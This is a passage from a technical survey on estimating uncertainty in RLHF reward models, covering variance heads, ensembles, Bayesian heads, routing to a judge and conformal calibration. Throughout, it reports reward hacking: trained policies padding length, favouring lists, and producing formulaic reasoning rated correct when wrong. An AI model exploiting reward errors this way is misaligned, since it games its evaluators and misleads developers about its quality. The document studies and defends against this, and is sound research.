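A policy can also exploit errors on rare responses despite the KL penalty. If a kind of response makes up a fraction p of the reference policy's output, a policy can produce only that kind with a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 4.6 when p is 1% and 13.8 when p is one in a million. With β at 0.1, the penalties are 0.46 and 1.38 points, so a modestly inflated score is enough to outweigh them.

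A larger β gives more protection but limits real improvement. It also shrinks the penalty σ²/2β, so the predicted variance has less effect. A developer relies most on the predicted variance when β is small, which is also when errors in it have the largest effect.

### Labelling the policy's new responses

Another reply is that developers can collect new labels as training proceeds. Optimization makes this efficient because it tends to select responses that the reward model has misjudged. In the best-of-1,000 example, about eight of ten winning responses would be misjudged, while ten random responses would have only a 10% chance of including even one. Developers who labeled the winners would see at once that the scores were wrong, and retraining on enough of these labels could correct the mean, the variance or both.

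Abbas and colleagues' Acrobot agent benefited from this kind of updating. For a language model, every round requires new human judgments, which help only if the annotators recognize the defect. If a proof contains an error that experts usually overlook, their labels will confirm the proof's inflated score. Retraining must also be able to change the hidden state, not just the variance head.

Even with perfect annotators, one round of labelling may not be enough. Suppose that the misjudged 1% consists of ten unrelated defects, each in 0.1% of responses, and that each round corrects one of them. At n = 1,000, the chance that a misjudged response wins falls from 83% to 80% after the first round, and is still 59% after the fifth. It falls faster if a round corrects several defects at once. New labels work well when blind spots are few and easy to recognize, but the predicted variance doesn't show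 how many remain.

### A rough penalty in model-based reinforcement learning

A more modest defence of predicted variance is that an inaccurate penalty can still be useful if it delays overoptimization. The best evidence comes from offline model-based reinforcement learning, where a network learns from a fixed dataset to predict how a simulated robot will move, and a policy then trains on those predictions. The policy can exploit errors in the predictions, much as a language model can exploit errors in a reward model.

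Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty for uncertain predictions from the reward at each step. They proved that this is safe if the penalty always covers the effect of the prediction error. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalized return, where the return is the total reward over time, and let π be any other policy. Then

true return of π̂ ≥ penalized return of π̂ ≥ penalized return of π ≥ true return of π − 2 × (total expected penalty for π).

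The selection argument casts doubt on the first inequality, which requires the penalty to cover the errors along the path that π̂ takes. Training selected that path because its penalized return was high.

In practice, Yu and colleagues had no penalty with this property. They trained several networks with variance heads by maximum likelihood and used the largest predicted standard deviation, acknowledging that it came with no theoretical guarantee. They tested it on two tasks that required behavior outside the dataset. In one, a simulated cheetah had to jump, although the data only showed it running. In the other, a four-legged "ant" had to run at an angle of 30 degrees instead of straight ahead. The average returns were:

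| Penalty | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| None | −981 | 19 |
| Learned variance | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True prediction error | 3,819 | Not available |

A penalty based on the learned variance did as well as one based on the true error, which a developer could not normally compute. The size of the benefit on the cheetah task is uncertain, because the runs without a penalty varied enormously and a closely related algorithm, also without a penalty, averaged 2,971. On the ant task, both versions without a penalty scored close to zero. The method worked when the ant had to run at 45 degrees, but failed at 60 and 90 degrees.

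These results show that a learned variance can protect a policy that moves some way beyond the training data, but not that it did so by identifying prediction errors. *COMBO* (2021) used linear regression to compare the same kind of predicted variance with the true errors on the same two tasks, and found that the variance could not predict the errors accurately. A method that penalizes simulated behavior outside the dataset, without estimating uncertainty, did better on both tasks, with average returns of 5,309 and 2,777.

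*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to doubt the usual explanation that prediction errors are the main problem. Replacing the learned network with the true simulator, which makes no prediction errors, reduced the uncertainty penalties to zero. Training then failed on most tasks in a standard benchmark, although the usual explanation implies that the policies should have improved.

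Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short simulated runs that these methods use. Some states can appear only at the last step of a run, so the algorithm uses estimates of their future value without ever correcting them. The policy then learns to reach the states whose values are most overestimated. Inflated rewards do not explain the resulting estimates, because they would have had to be around 100 million, and the policy's rewards stayed below 10. They conclude that the uncertainty penalties had mainly been suppressing this problem by accident.

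Reinforcement learning for language models usually scores complete responses, so it doesn't have the same problem with short runs. The penalty's success in simulated control is therefore weaker evidence that it would help with reward models, because part of what it fixed there may not exist in language model training.

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by measuring the errors directly. They trained policies inside the learned networks without any penalty and kept the five whose predicted returns were most inflated. They then replayed these policies' simulated steps in the true simulator and compared the largest predicted variance with the actual error at each step. For comparison, they did the same with data that other policies had collected. The rank correlations were:

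| Task and measure | Other policies' data | Exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, learned variance | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| HalfCheetah, ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Hopper, learned variance | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hopper, ensemble standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines the networks' predicted variances with their disagreement. Optimization made both measures less informative on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper, and even 0.58 is still useful. Averaged over both tasks, learned variance was higher for a step with an error in the top 1% than for a step with a smaller error 92% of the time. Picking out those large errors was harder. The average precision, roughly the share of flagged steps that really had such an error, was only 0.20, compared with the 0.01 expected from random flags.

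The penalty also needed careful tuning. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings on 12 datasets and selected the learned variance for three, with penalty weights from 4.6 to 39. *COMBO* notes that researchers often tuned such settings by running policies in the real environment. For a language model, this would mean having people judge the responses of many trained policies, which a reward model is meant to avoid.

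The correlations are the most direct evidence against the strongest version of the selection argument, since the variance remained informative on policies that exploited the network. However, Lu and colleagues trained those policies without a penalty, so training did not favor responses with understated variances. A stricter test would train policies against the penalized reward and repeat the comparison several times during training. The win rates from PPO runs with URM and PURM are not a substitute, because a policy can improve under a penalty whether or not the predicted variance still tracks the errors.

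## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained separately on the same task, usually with the same data but different random starting weights. The members should score a response similarly when the training data determine its score, but their scores spread out when the data leave it open, because each member extrapolates differently.

This spread estimates the part of the total variance that comes from model uncertainty, which a variance head isn't trained to predict. For the contested response with 10,000 ratings, every member would predict a mean of about 5, so their predictions would barely differ, while an ideal variance head would output 9. For the unfamiliar response that every annotator would rate 3, one member might predict 7 and the others 2 or 4. That spread would indicate that the predictions are unreliable, even though no training label covers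 the response.

### Combining disagreement with predicted variance

An ensemble can also estimate label noise if each member has a variance head. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained several networks with the Gaussian likelihood loss and averaged their predictions. If member m predicts a mean of μₘ and a variance of σₘ², and the average of the M means is μ̄, the ensemble's total variance is

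(1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

This is the law of total variance applied to the M members. The first sum is the label noise and the second is the disagreement among members, so a developer who wants to penalize only model uncertainty can use the second sum alone.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended an ensemble of five networks by default. Random starting weights and data order made the networks different enough for the ensemble to work. Training each network on its own random resample of the data made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On a cubic curve with 20 noisy points, disagreement between the networks was a poorer estimate of uncertainty on its own than a learned variance. Adding an ensemble to the learned variance helped most on inputs far from the training data.

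Reward models trained on comparisons usually have no variance head, so an ensemble of them provides only the disagreement.

### Aggregation rules

A policy needs a single reward, so the developer has to combine the members' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance between members. Here they are for two invented responses, with λ at 0.5:

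| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8, 7, 9, 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 4.8 |
| B | 6, 6, 5, 7, 6 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 |

The mean selects A and the other two rules select B. Selecting B is right if four members overrate A and probably wrong if the fifth member underrates it, but which of these is true can't be determined from the scores alone.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the adversary argument that produced the penalty σ²/2β. When the predicted distribution is simply the K members' scores rᵢ, the effective reward is

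−β log[(1/K) Σ exp(−rᵢ/β)].

This approaches the mean when β is large and the minimum when β is small. The variance penalty is an approximation that is exact when the scores are normally distributed, but it can be too large when there are only a handful of scores. With β at 0.5, the full formula gives response A a reward of 3.8, while the approximation gives 2.6, which is below every member's score.

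Five scores are also too few to estimate a variance well. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of the estimate with K members is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% with five. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. Even with the standard correction for small samples, an estimate from five members falls below a quarter of the true variance 9% of the time. About 90 of every 1,000 responses would therefore get an estimate that low by chance, and optimization favors those responses.

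### Centering the scores

Reward models trained on comparisons learn only differences between scores, so each ensemble member can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. Suppose two members both give response D a score of 3, but give response E scores of 5 and 1. The variance between members is 0 for D and 4 for E. If the second member adds 10 to both of its scores, they become 13 and 11. The variance is then 25 for D and 9 for E, so a variance penalty would favor E, even though E is the response the members disagree about. The minimum rule would always use the first member's score, as if there were no ensemble. The added constant does not change how the mean rule ranks the responses.

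*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solved this by adding a small multiple of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the training loss. The term pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero without restricting the gap between them. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and describes this centering as crucial but often overlooked. Reward models trained on ratings don't need it, because the ratings fix the zero point.

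### An early negative result

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran the first careful test of ensembles for language reward models. They used disagreement between ensemble members to decide which pairs of summaries people should label, expecting labels to be most informative where the members disagreed. For their main reward models, which had 417 million parameters, they could choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. Choosing by disagreement was no better than choosing at random.

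To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error, although the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated.

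Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Fine-tuning works with few labels because the network stays close to its starting point, but this also keeps the members close to one another. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models instead.

### Ensembles against a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles under optimization pressure using the synthetic design from 2022. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled responses to about 46,000 prompts. The proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. In some experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds.

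In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy, and by about 75% with noisy labels. Using the ensemble's minimum score or a variance penalty did not lead to overoptimization, but using the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it while barely lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, stopping it took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score noticeably.

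Coste and colleagues also tracked disagreement during PPO. With noisy labels, it rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximized the mean, but to only about 1.2 times when the reward included a variance penalty. Disagreement can stay low even when a policy exploits errors common to all the members, but the better gold scores indicate that the penalty helped here.

### Different pretraining

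Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suggestion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the three tasks used human preferences, for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue. The third rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with their source.

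On held-out data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less, but they diverged on optimized responses. When two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidates, their top-scored responses differed more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining also tended to overrate each other's top-scored responses, so an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning misses some errors.

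The benefit of varied pretraining was consistent but moderate. With the largest reward models on the summary task, best-of-n responses beat the starting policy's this often, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretraining | 90.0% |

These ensembles averaged their members' rewards. Other ways of combining the rewards made little difference, and taking the minimum was generally worse. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging away individual errors rather than from using disagreement to measure uncertainty. Coste and colleagues had found a larger advantage for conservative rules such as the minimum, but mainly when labels were artificially reversed.

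In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell during training. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. A separate language model not trained on the preference data detected more overoptimization than the larger reward model did. Judges trained on the same preferences as the ensemble can miss the same errors it does.

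Even the best ensembles could be exploited in some obvious ways. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another they became shorter and dropped numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so the spread of their scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved toward outputs on which all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

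### Cheaper ensembles

Running five large reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of running one. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) describes two designs that need less of both. In one, the members share a language model and each has its own linear head. In the other, each member also has its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), which consists of small trainable matrices whose product is added to the shared model's weights. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

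Sharing parameters between ensemble members doesn't always make the ensemble worse. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model reached a gold score under PPO similar to that of three full reward models, after one epoch of training instead of three. Banerjee and colleagues attached extra heads to a partly trained reward model and found that the resulting ten heads still gave different scores to the same responses.

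Suppose the members have separate linear heads on a frozen backbone, so that each member's score is w·h, where h is the hidden state. If a feature never differed between two compared responses, training leaves each head's random starting weight on it unchanged, so the members disagree when the feature appears. If those weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, a new feature of length 3 gives the members' scores a standard deviation of 0.3, whatever its direction. By contrast, the output of the linear variance head described earlier falls for about half of all new directions.

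Weight decay would shrink those random weights toward zero and remove the disagreement, so *RewardUQ* instead pulls each head toward its own starting weights. On features the data do cover, the comparison loss usually has a single best set of weights, so the heads come to agree. Like a variance head, the heads can't distinguish a flawed proof from a correct one with the same hidden state.

Adapters can change the hidden state itself, so they allow more diversity. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than linear heads. But *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that ordinary LoRA members were too alike to estimate uncertainty well. Its method stacks the members' adapter matrices into one large matrix and rewards a high nuclear norm, the sum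 of the singular values. This norm is a proxy for rank, which is lowest when all the members are identical. Different weights don't guarantee different errors, though, since two networks can compute the same function with different weights.

### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each member's error as c + u, where c is common to all the members and u is that member's own. If these parts are independent and there are J members, then

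- the variance of the average score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, and
- the expected disagreement is (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

Adding members reduces only the second part of the error. The shared part doesn't affect the disagreement between members, and no formula can recover it from the scores, because the scores would be the same if a response were h points better and every member's error h points lower. For example, a response with scores of 9, 9, 8, 9 and 10 beats responses A and B under all three aggregation rules, whether it is excellent or has a flaw that every member overlooks. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a human judgment or a check of the final answer.

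How much an ensemble reduces error variance depends on the correlation ρ between its members' errors. J members reduce it as much as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of members is equivalent to more than 2.

Afrin and Shihab estimate that four evaluators were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Studies of language models that judge text, rather than trained reward models, find similar reductions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed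 don't eliminate the shared errors.

Conservative aggregation helped little in Afrin and Shihab's own comparison. An ensemble of five evaluators chose among 32 candidate answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.0% of the time with the mean and 10.8% with either the minimum or a disagreement penalty, a difference that chance could easily explain. The ensemble did reduce the inflation of the chosen answers' scores. Only 3% of the policy's answers were correct, so stronger policies may give different results.

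### Long training against several evaluators

More recent experiments apply stronger or repeated optimization. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. Four language models from different families, including the policy itself, estimated the probability that each answer was correct, and the reward was the average of the logarithms of these probabilities. Accuracy improved at first, but with extended training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator. The policy had found formulaic reasoning that most evaluators rated highly even when the answer was wrong.

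This is a harder test of diversity than changing a random seed, because different developers had pretrained the evaluators on different data. The reward was also already somewhat pessimistic, because it averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities. If three evaluators give an answer a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 for an answer that all four rate at 50%. But Rentschler and Roberts did not test an explicit penalty for disagreement. When the policy was its own sole evaluator, showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of prompts greatly reduced the collapse.

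*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining the reward model over four rounds. In each round, a gold model labeled the latest policy's responses, and a new reward model was trained on them. Some runs averaged the rewards from all previous rounds' reward models or took the minimum. Overoptimization decreased over the rounds, but a small amount remained with every option tested.

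Disagreement between reward models may predict quality best on responses that a disagreement penalty would eliminate anyway. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) compared two reward models with different seeds. The correlation between their disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 on ordinary responses, but −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to produce unfamiliar, high-disagreement text. A penalty should therefore keep a policy away from the worst of these responses, but the disagreement that remains may predict quality poorly.

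### Fooling every member at once

The selection argument also applies to ensembles, but exploitable responses are harder for the policy to find. The policy can exploit a variance head with a response on which one network outputs an inflated mean and a small variance, whereas exploiting an ensemble with a disagreement penalty requires a response that several networks overrate by similar amounts.

Suppose that each of five members badly overrates 1% of responses, and that these errors are independent. All five would then overrate only one response in 10 billion. A policy that wrote only such responses would have a KL divergence of 23 from its starting point, compared with 4.6 for a policy that exploited the errors of one member. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty would be 2.3 points instead of 0.46. But if the members also share an error that affects one response in 1,000, the policy can exploit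 it at a divergence of 6.9 and a penalty of 0.69 points. Adding more members with the same error wouldn't change those numbers.

Averaging also changes which errors selection favors. Let true quality have a variance of 1, and let each member's error have a shared part and a private part, each with a variance of 0.5. If all of these are independent and normally distributed, each extra point of average score consists of:

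| Members | Quality | Shared error | Private error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The ensemble improves quality at every level of selection, but more of each point also comes from the errors that disagreement can't reveal.

Ensemble members trained on the same preference data will share at least the errors in those data. If annotators regularly prefer confident proofs that contain an invalid step, reward models can all learn the same preference, even if they differ in seed, architecture and pretraining. Training some members on labels from experts who check each step would make them disagree with the rest about such proofs, and a disagreement penalty could then lower the reward for those proofs.

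## Bayesian reward models and calibrated intervals

A Bayesian reward model estimates model uncertainty from a single trained network instead of an ensemble, by finding which other weights would have explained the training comparisons almost as well. A calibrated interval is a range of plausible ratings. It can be built from any uncertainty estimate, and held-out labels determine how wide it must be.

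### A Bayesian linear head

The simplest Bayesian reward model keeps the language model fixed and learns a distribution over only the last layer's weights. The language model converts a prompt and response into a feature vector z, and the score is θ·z, where θ is the vector of last-layer weights. Before looking at the data, the developer assumes that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the recorded comparisons to give a posterior distribution, which favors weights that explain the annotators' choices.

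The Bradley-Terry formula gives a posterior with no simple form, so developers replace it with a normal distribution, a method called the Laplace approximation. The method centers the distribution on the most probable weights, which ordinary training finds if the loss includes a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². It then measures how sharply the total loss curves around that point, because a sharp curve means that other weights fit much worse.

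If the two responses in a comparison differ by d = z⁺ − z⁻, and the reward model gives the recorded choice a probability of p, the second derivative of the loss is p(1 − p)ddᵀ. Adding up all the comparisons and the prior gives the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ + λI.

The posterior covariance of the weights is H⁻¹, so the score has a standard deviation of

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Unlike a variance head, the Bayesian head measures coverage, or how thoroughly the comparisons cover each direction in the feature space. The annotators' choices affect H only through p. *RewardUQ* drops the factor p(1 − p) to save computation, so its version of u depends only on which responses were in the data.

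Here is an invented case with two features and λ = 1. The comparisons contribute 1,000 units to H for one feature, which would take 4,000 evenly matched pairs that differ by one unit. They contribute nothing for the other feature. H is then a diagonal matrix with entries of 1,001 and 1:

| Features of the response | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.03 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| (0, −1) | 1.00 |
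| (0, 3) | 3.00 |

Unlike the output of a linear variance head, the uncertainty rises in both directions along the untested feature. The prior causes this, and the developer sets its scale by choosing λ.

### Features that always occur together

A feature that never varied in the comparisons can't inflate the score, because its most probable weight is zero. Features that always varied together are more dangerous. Suppose that better responses in the training data were always longer by a matching amount. The comparisons then determine only the sum of the weights on quality and length, and the penalty on squared weights divides that sum equally between them.

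Suppose quality and length each have a weight of 1, with 1,000 units of data along their shared direction. A response with one unit of each feature scores 2, with a standard deviation of 0.04. A response with one unit of length and no added quality scores 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The Bayesian head therefore flags the error in Gao and colleagues' example, where a reward model overvalues length.

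Whether the growing standard deviation is enough to deter padding depends on the penalty. With L units of padding, the score is L and the standard deviation is 0.71L. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.29L, so more padding still raises the penalized score. Subtracting half the variance leaves L − 0.25L², which peaks at two units of padding and is negative beyond four. A variance penalty with any positive coefficient eventually stops this exploit, while a standard deviation penalty stops it only if its coefficient is above 1.4.

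Like the output of a variance head, u depends on the response only through z, so a flawed proof gets the same uncertainty as a correct one with the same features. With features of (1, 0), the standard deviation would be 0.03 even if the score were six points too high. More training data of the usual kind would reduce the standard deviation further.

The linear head also assigns low uncertainty when it extrapolates along features that the data cover well. In the first example, the score of a response with features (100, 0) has a standard deviation of only 3.2. If the weight is 1, that score is 100, although the responses in each training pair differed by just one unit.

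### Uncertainty about a difference

Some features, such as the subject of the prompt, are the same for every response to that prompt. They cancel in every comparison, so H contains no data about them and the uncertainty about their weights stays at the prior level. Adding such a feature with a value of 2 to the two-feature case raises the standard deviation of response (1, 0) from 0.03 to 2.00 and that of response (0, 1) from 1.00 to 2.24. A penalty of one standard deviation would then separate the responses by 0.24 points instead of 0.97.

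Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, consider this a fundamental problem for reward models that learn to score single responses from comparisons. One remedy is to center the scores, as some ensembles do. Another is to measure the uncertainty of the difference between two scores by replacing z with z − z′ in the formula for u, which cancels the features the two responses share.

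### Laplace on low-rank adapters

Keeping the language model fixed ignores uncertainty about the features. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters, which change weights inside the network. The variance formula stays the same, except that the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights replaces z. The extra calculation comes after the reward model has been trained as usual.

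The experiments used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a proxy with 70 million and a policy with 1.4 billion. Best-of-n sampling went up to 12,500 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4. With the plain proxy, the gold score eventually fell as n increased. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace variance or standard deviation from the proxy reward reduced this overoptimization. The two penalties performed similarly at moderate strength, but very large coefficients did more damage with the standard deviation.

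The penalty also grew as selection became stronger, so the estimated uncertainty rose with optimization pressure. This is encouraging, but the proxy was tiny and its errors may have been easy to detect. In a long reinforcement learning run against an unpenalized proxy, the policy ended up repeating phrases about ensuring quality. One such response scored 7.1 under the proxy and −0.9 under the gold model. The paper's conclusion claims a benefit in reinforcement learning too, but gives no measurements to support it.

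An ensemble of proxies did much better than a single proxy, and adding the Laplace penalty improved the ensemble further. The formula for the ensemble's variance treats the members' errors as independent and leaves out their disagreement. If each of five members has a variance of 1, the combined variance is 0.2, whether their scores are nearly identical or range from 3 to 9. Including the disagreement might therefore improve results further.

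A reward model can also be called Bayesian even though it learns its confidence as an output. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), the ideal confidence depends on the number of example comparisons in the prompt and on preset constants, not on how much training data resembles the response.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a judge

Xu and colleagues use a network that reads a prompt with two responses and predicts which one is better, instead of scoring each response separately. They measure uncertainty with a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which extends the Bayesian linear head in two ways. It limits how much some of the network's weight matrices can stretch a vector, so that distances between hidden states still reflect differences between inputs. It also converts the hidden state into many fixed random features,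 each the cosine of a random weighted sum, and applies the Laplace approximation to a linear head on those features.

The cosines fix the overconfident extrapolation of the plain linear head. Two pairs with similar hidden states have similar random features, which become almost unrelated as the hidden states move far apart. The uncertainty therefore rises toward a fixed maximum far from the training data in any direction.

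The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 comparisons. Adding the uncertainty estimate cost less than one point of accuracy. When the uncertainty of a pair exceeded a threshold, they asked DeepSeek-R1, a much larger language model that reasons before it answers, to decide instead. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy when the judge decided about 43% of pairs:

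| Benchmark | No judge | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | Judge decides all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 44.9% | 59.1% | 65.3% | 78.9% |

Using uncertainty to choose which pairs to send to the judge captured 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench but only 60% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. Those pairs test whether a reward model can resist an attractive style and notice small differences in content. The reward model alone did worse than chance on them, so it was often wrong on pairs where its uncertainty was too low to trigger a call to the judge. The conference poster from Xu and colleagues shows that the rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy for individual pairs was only about −0.2 on both benchmarks.

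The uncertain pairs also took the judge longer, which suggests they were harder. Even so, routing by uncertainty was more accurate for the same computing time. On RewardBench, it reached 89.2% in 245 seconds, while random routing reached 88.2% in 361 seconds.

Xu and colleagues then used the system in reinforcement learning. Their algorithm generates four responses to each prompt and rewards each one by its average lead over the other three, so it needs only pairwise differences. Training without the judge raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 24.5% to 28.1%. When 18% of pairs were sent to the judge, the win rate reached 29.8% if the pairs were chosen for their uncertainty and 28.5% if they were chosen at random.

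These gains are small, and one pass over about 20,000 prompts puts little optimization pressure on the reward model. Routing has an advantage over a penalty because the judge can confirm that an unusual response is good, whereas a penalty discourages it. But the selection argument still applies. A response that the reward model confidently overrates never reaches the judge, so the policy can keep exploiting the error.

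### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ*, from February 2026, compares four ways of estimating model uncertainty under the same conditions:

- 20 small network heads on a fixed language model
- 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head
- 20 random dropout masks, which switch off parts of the last hidden state, applied to a policy trained with DPO
- the Bayesian linear head

The researchers started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. Because of the cost, they tested the adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. They trained on sets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench.

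Each method gives a score and a range around it. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two responses don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

C₊/(T + 0.2F) − C₋/(F + 0.2T),

where T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and C₊ and C₋ are how many of each are confident. If 60 of 80 correct predictions and 10 of 20 wrong ones are confident, the result is 0.44. If the method became confident about everything, it would fall to 0.40.

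The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the small network heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Initialization and model size mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did well when they started from a Skywork reward model already trained on about 26 million comparisons, but did worse than the adapters and dropout when they started from a general language model.

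This fits the formula for u, which can only be as informative as the features in z. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The comparison does not include variance heads. It also deliberately omits policy training, to isolate the quality of the estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning.

### Quantile heads

A reward model trained on ratings can use a quantile head to predict the range of likely ratings without assuming a normal distribution. The head has several outputs, each predicting a different percentile. Dorka applied quantile regression to reward models in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024).

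Training uses the pinball loss. For the output q at level τ and a rating y, the loss is τ(y − q) if y is higher than q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is lower. At τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 when q is one point too low and 0.1 when it is one point too high. The average loss is then lowest when 90% of ratings fall below q.

The pinball loss avoids two problems of the Gaussian likelihood loss. It can't fall below zero, so a model can't keep lowering it without limit by shrinking the predicted range. It also doesn't divide errors by a predicted variance. The gradient with respect to the predicted median has magnitude ½ however large the error is, so hard examples don't lose influence.

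But a quantile head still mainly measures label noise. For the contested response from earlier, the 5th percentile is 2 and the 95th is 8, no matter how many ratings there are. If a network memorizes a single rating per response, all the percentiles can collapse onto that rating. For an unfamiliar response, the interval's width again depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Conformal calibration

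Conformal prediction uses held-out ratings to correct ranges that are too narrow or too wide. Pan and colleagues apply it to a quantile head in their June 2026 method, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM). The predicted percentiles divide the rating scale into bins that should be equally probable. For each held-out response, UARM checks the narrowest single bin, then the narrowest block of two neighboring bins, and so on, and records the number of bins in the first block that includes the actual rating.

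Suppose there are 99 held-out ratings and the target is 90% coverage. UARM sorts the 99 counts and takes the 90th smallest. If a new response resembles the held-out ones, its count is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the chosen count. A block with the chosen number of bins therefore has at least a 90% chance of covering the new rating, even if the reward model is poor.

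The proof requires exchangeability, which means that the new response could swap places with any held-out response without changing their joint probability. The guarantee also holds only on average over responses. Calibration chooses the same number of bins for every response, so it can't widen the range only for those that the reward model misjudges.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the width identifies accurate predictions. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the mean squared error on that half. They used a random half for the baseline without an uncertainty estimate. These are some of the results:

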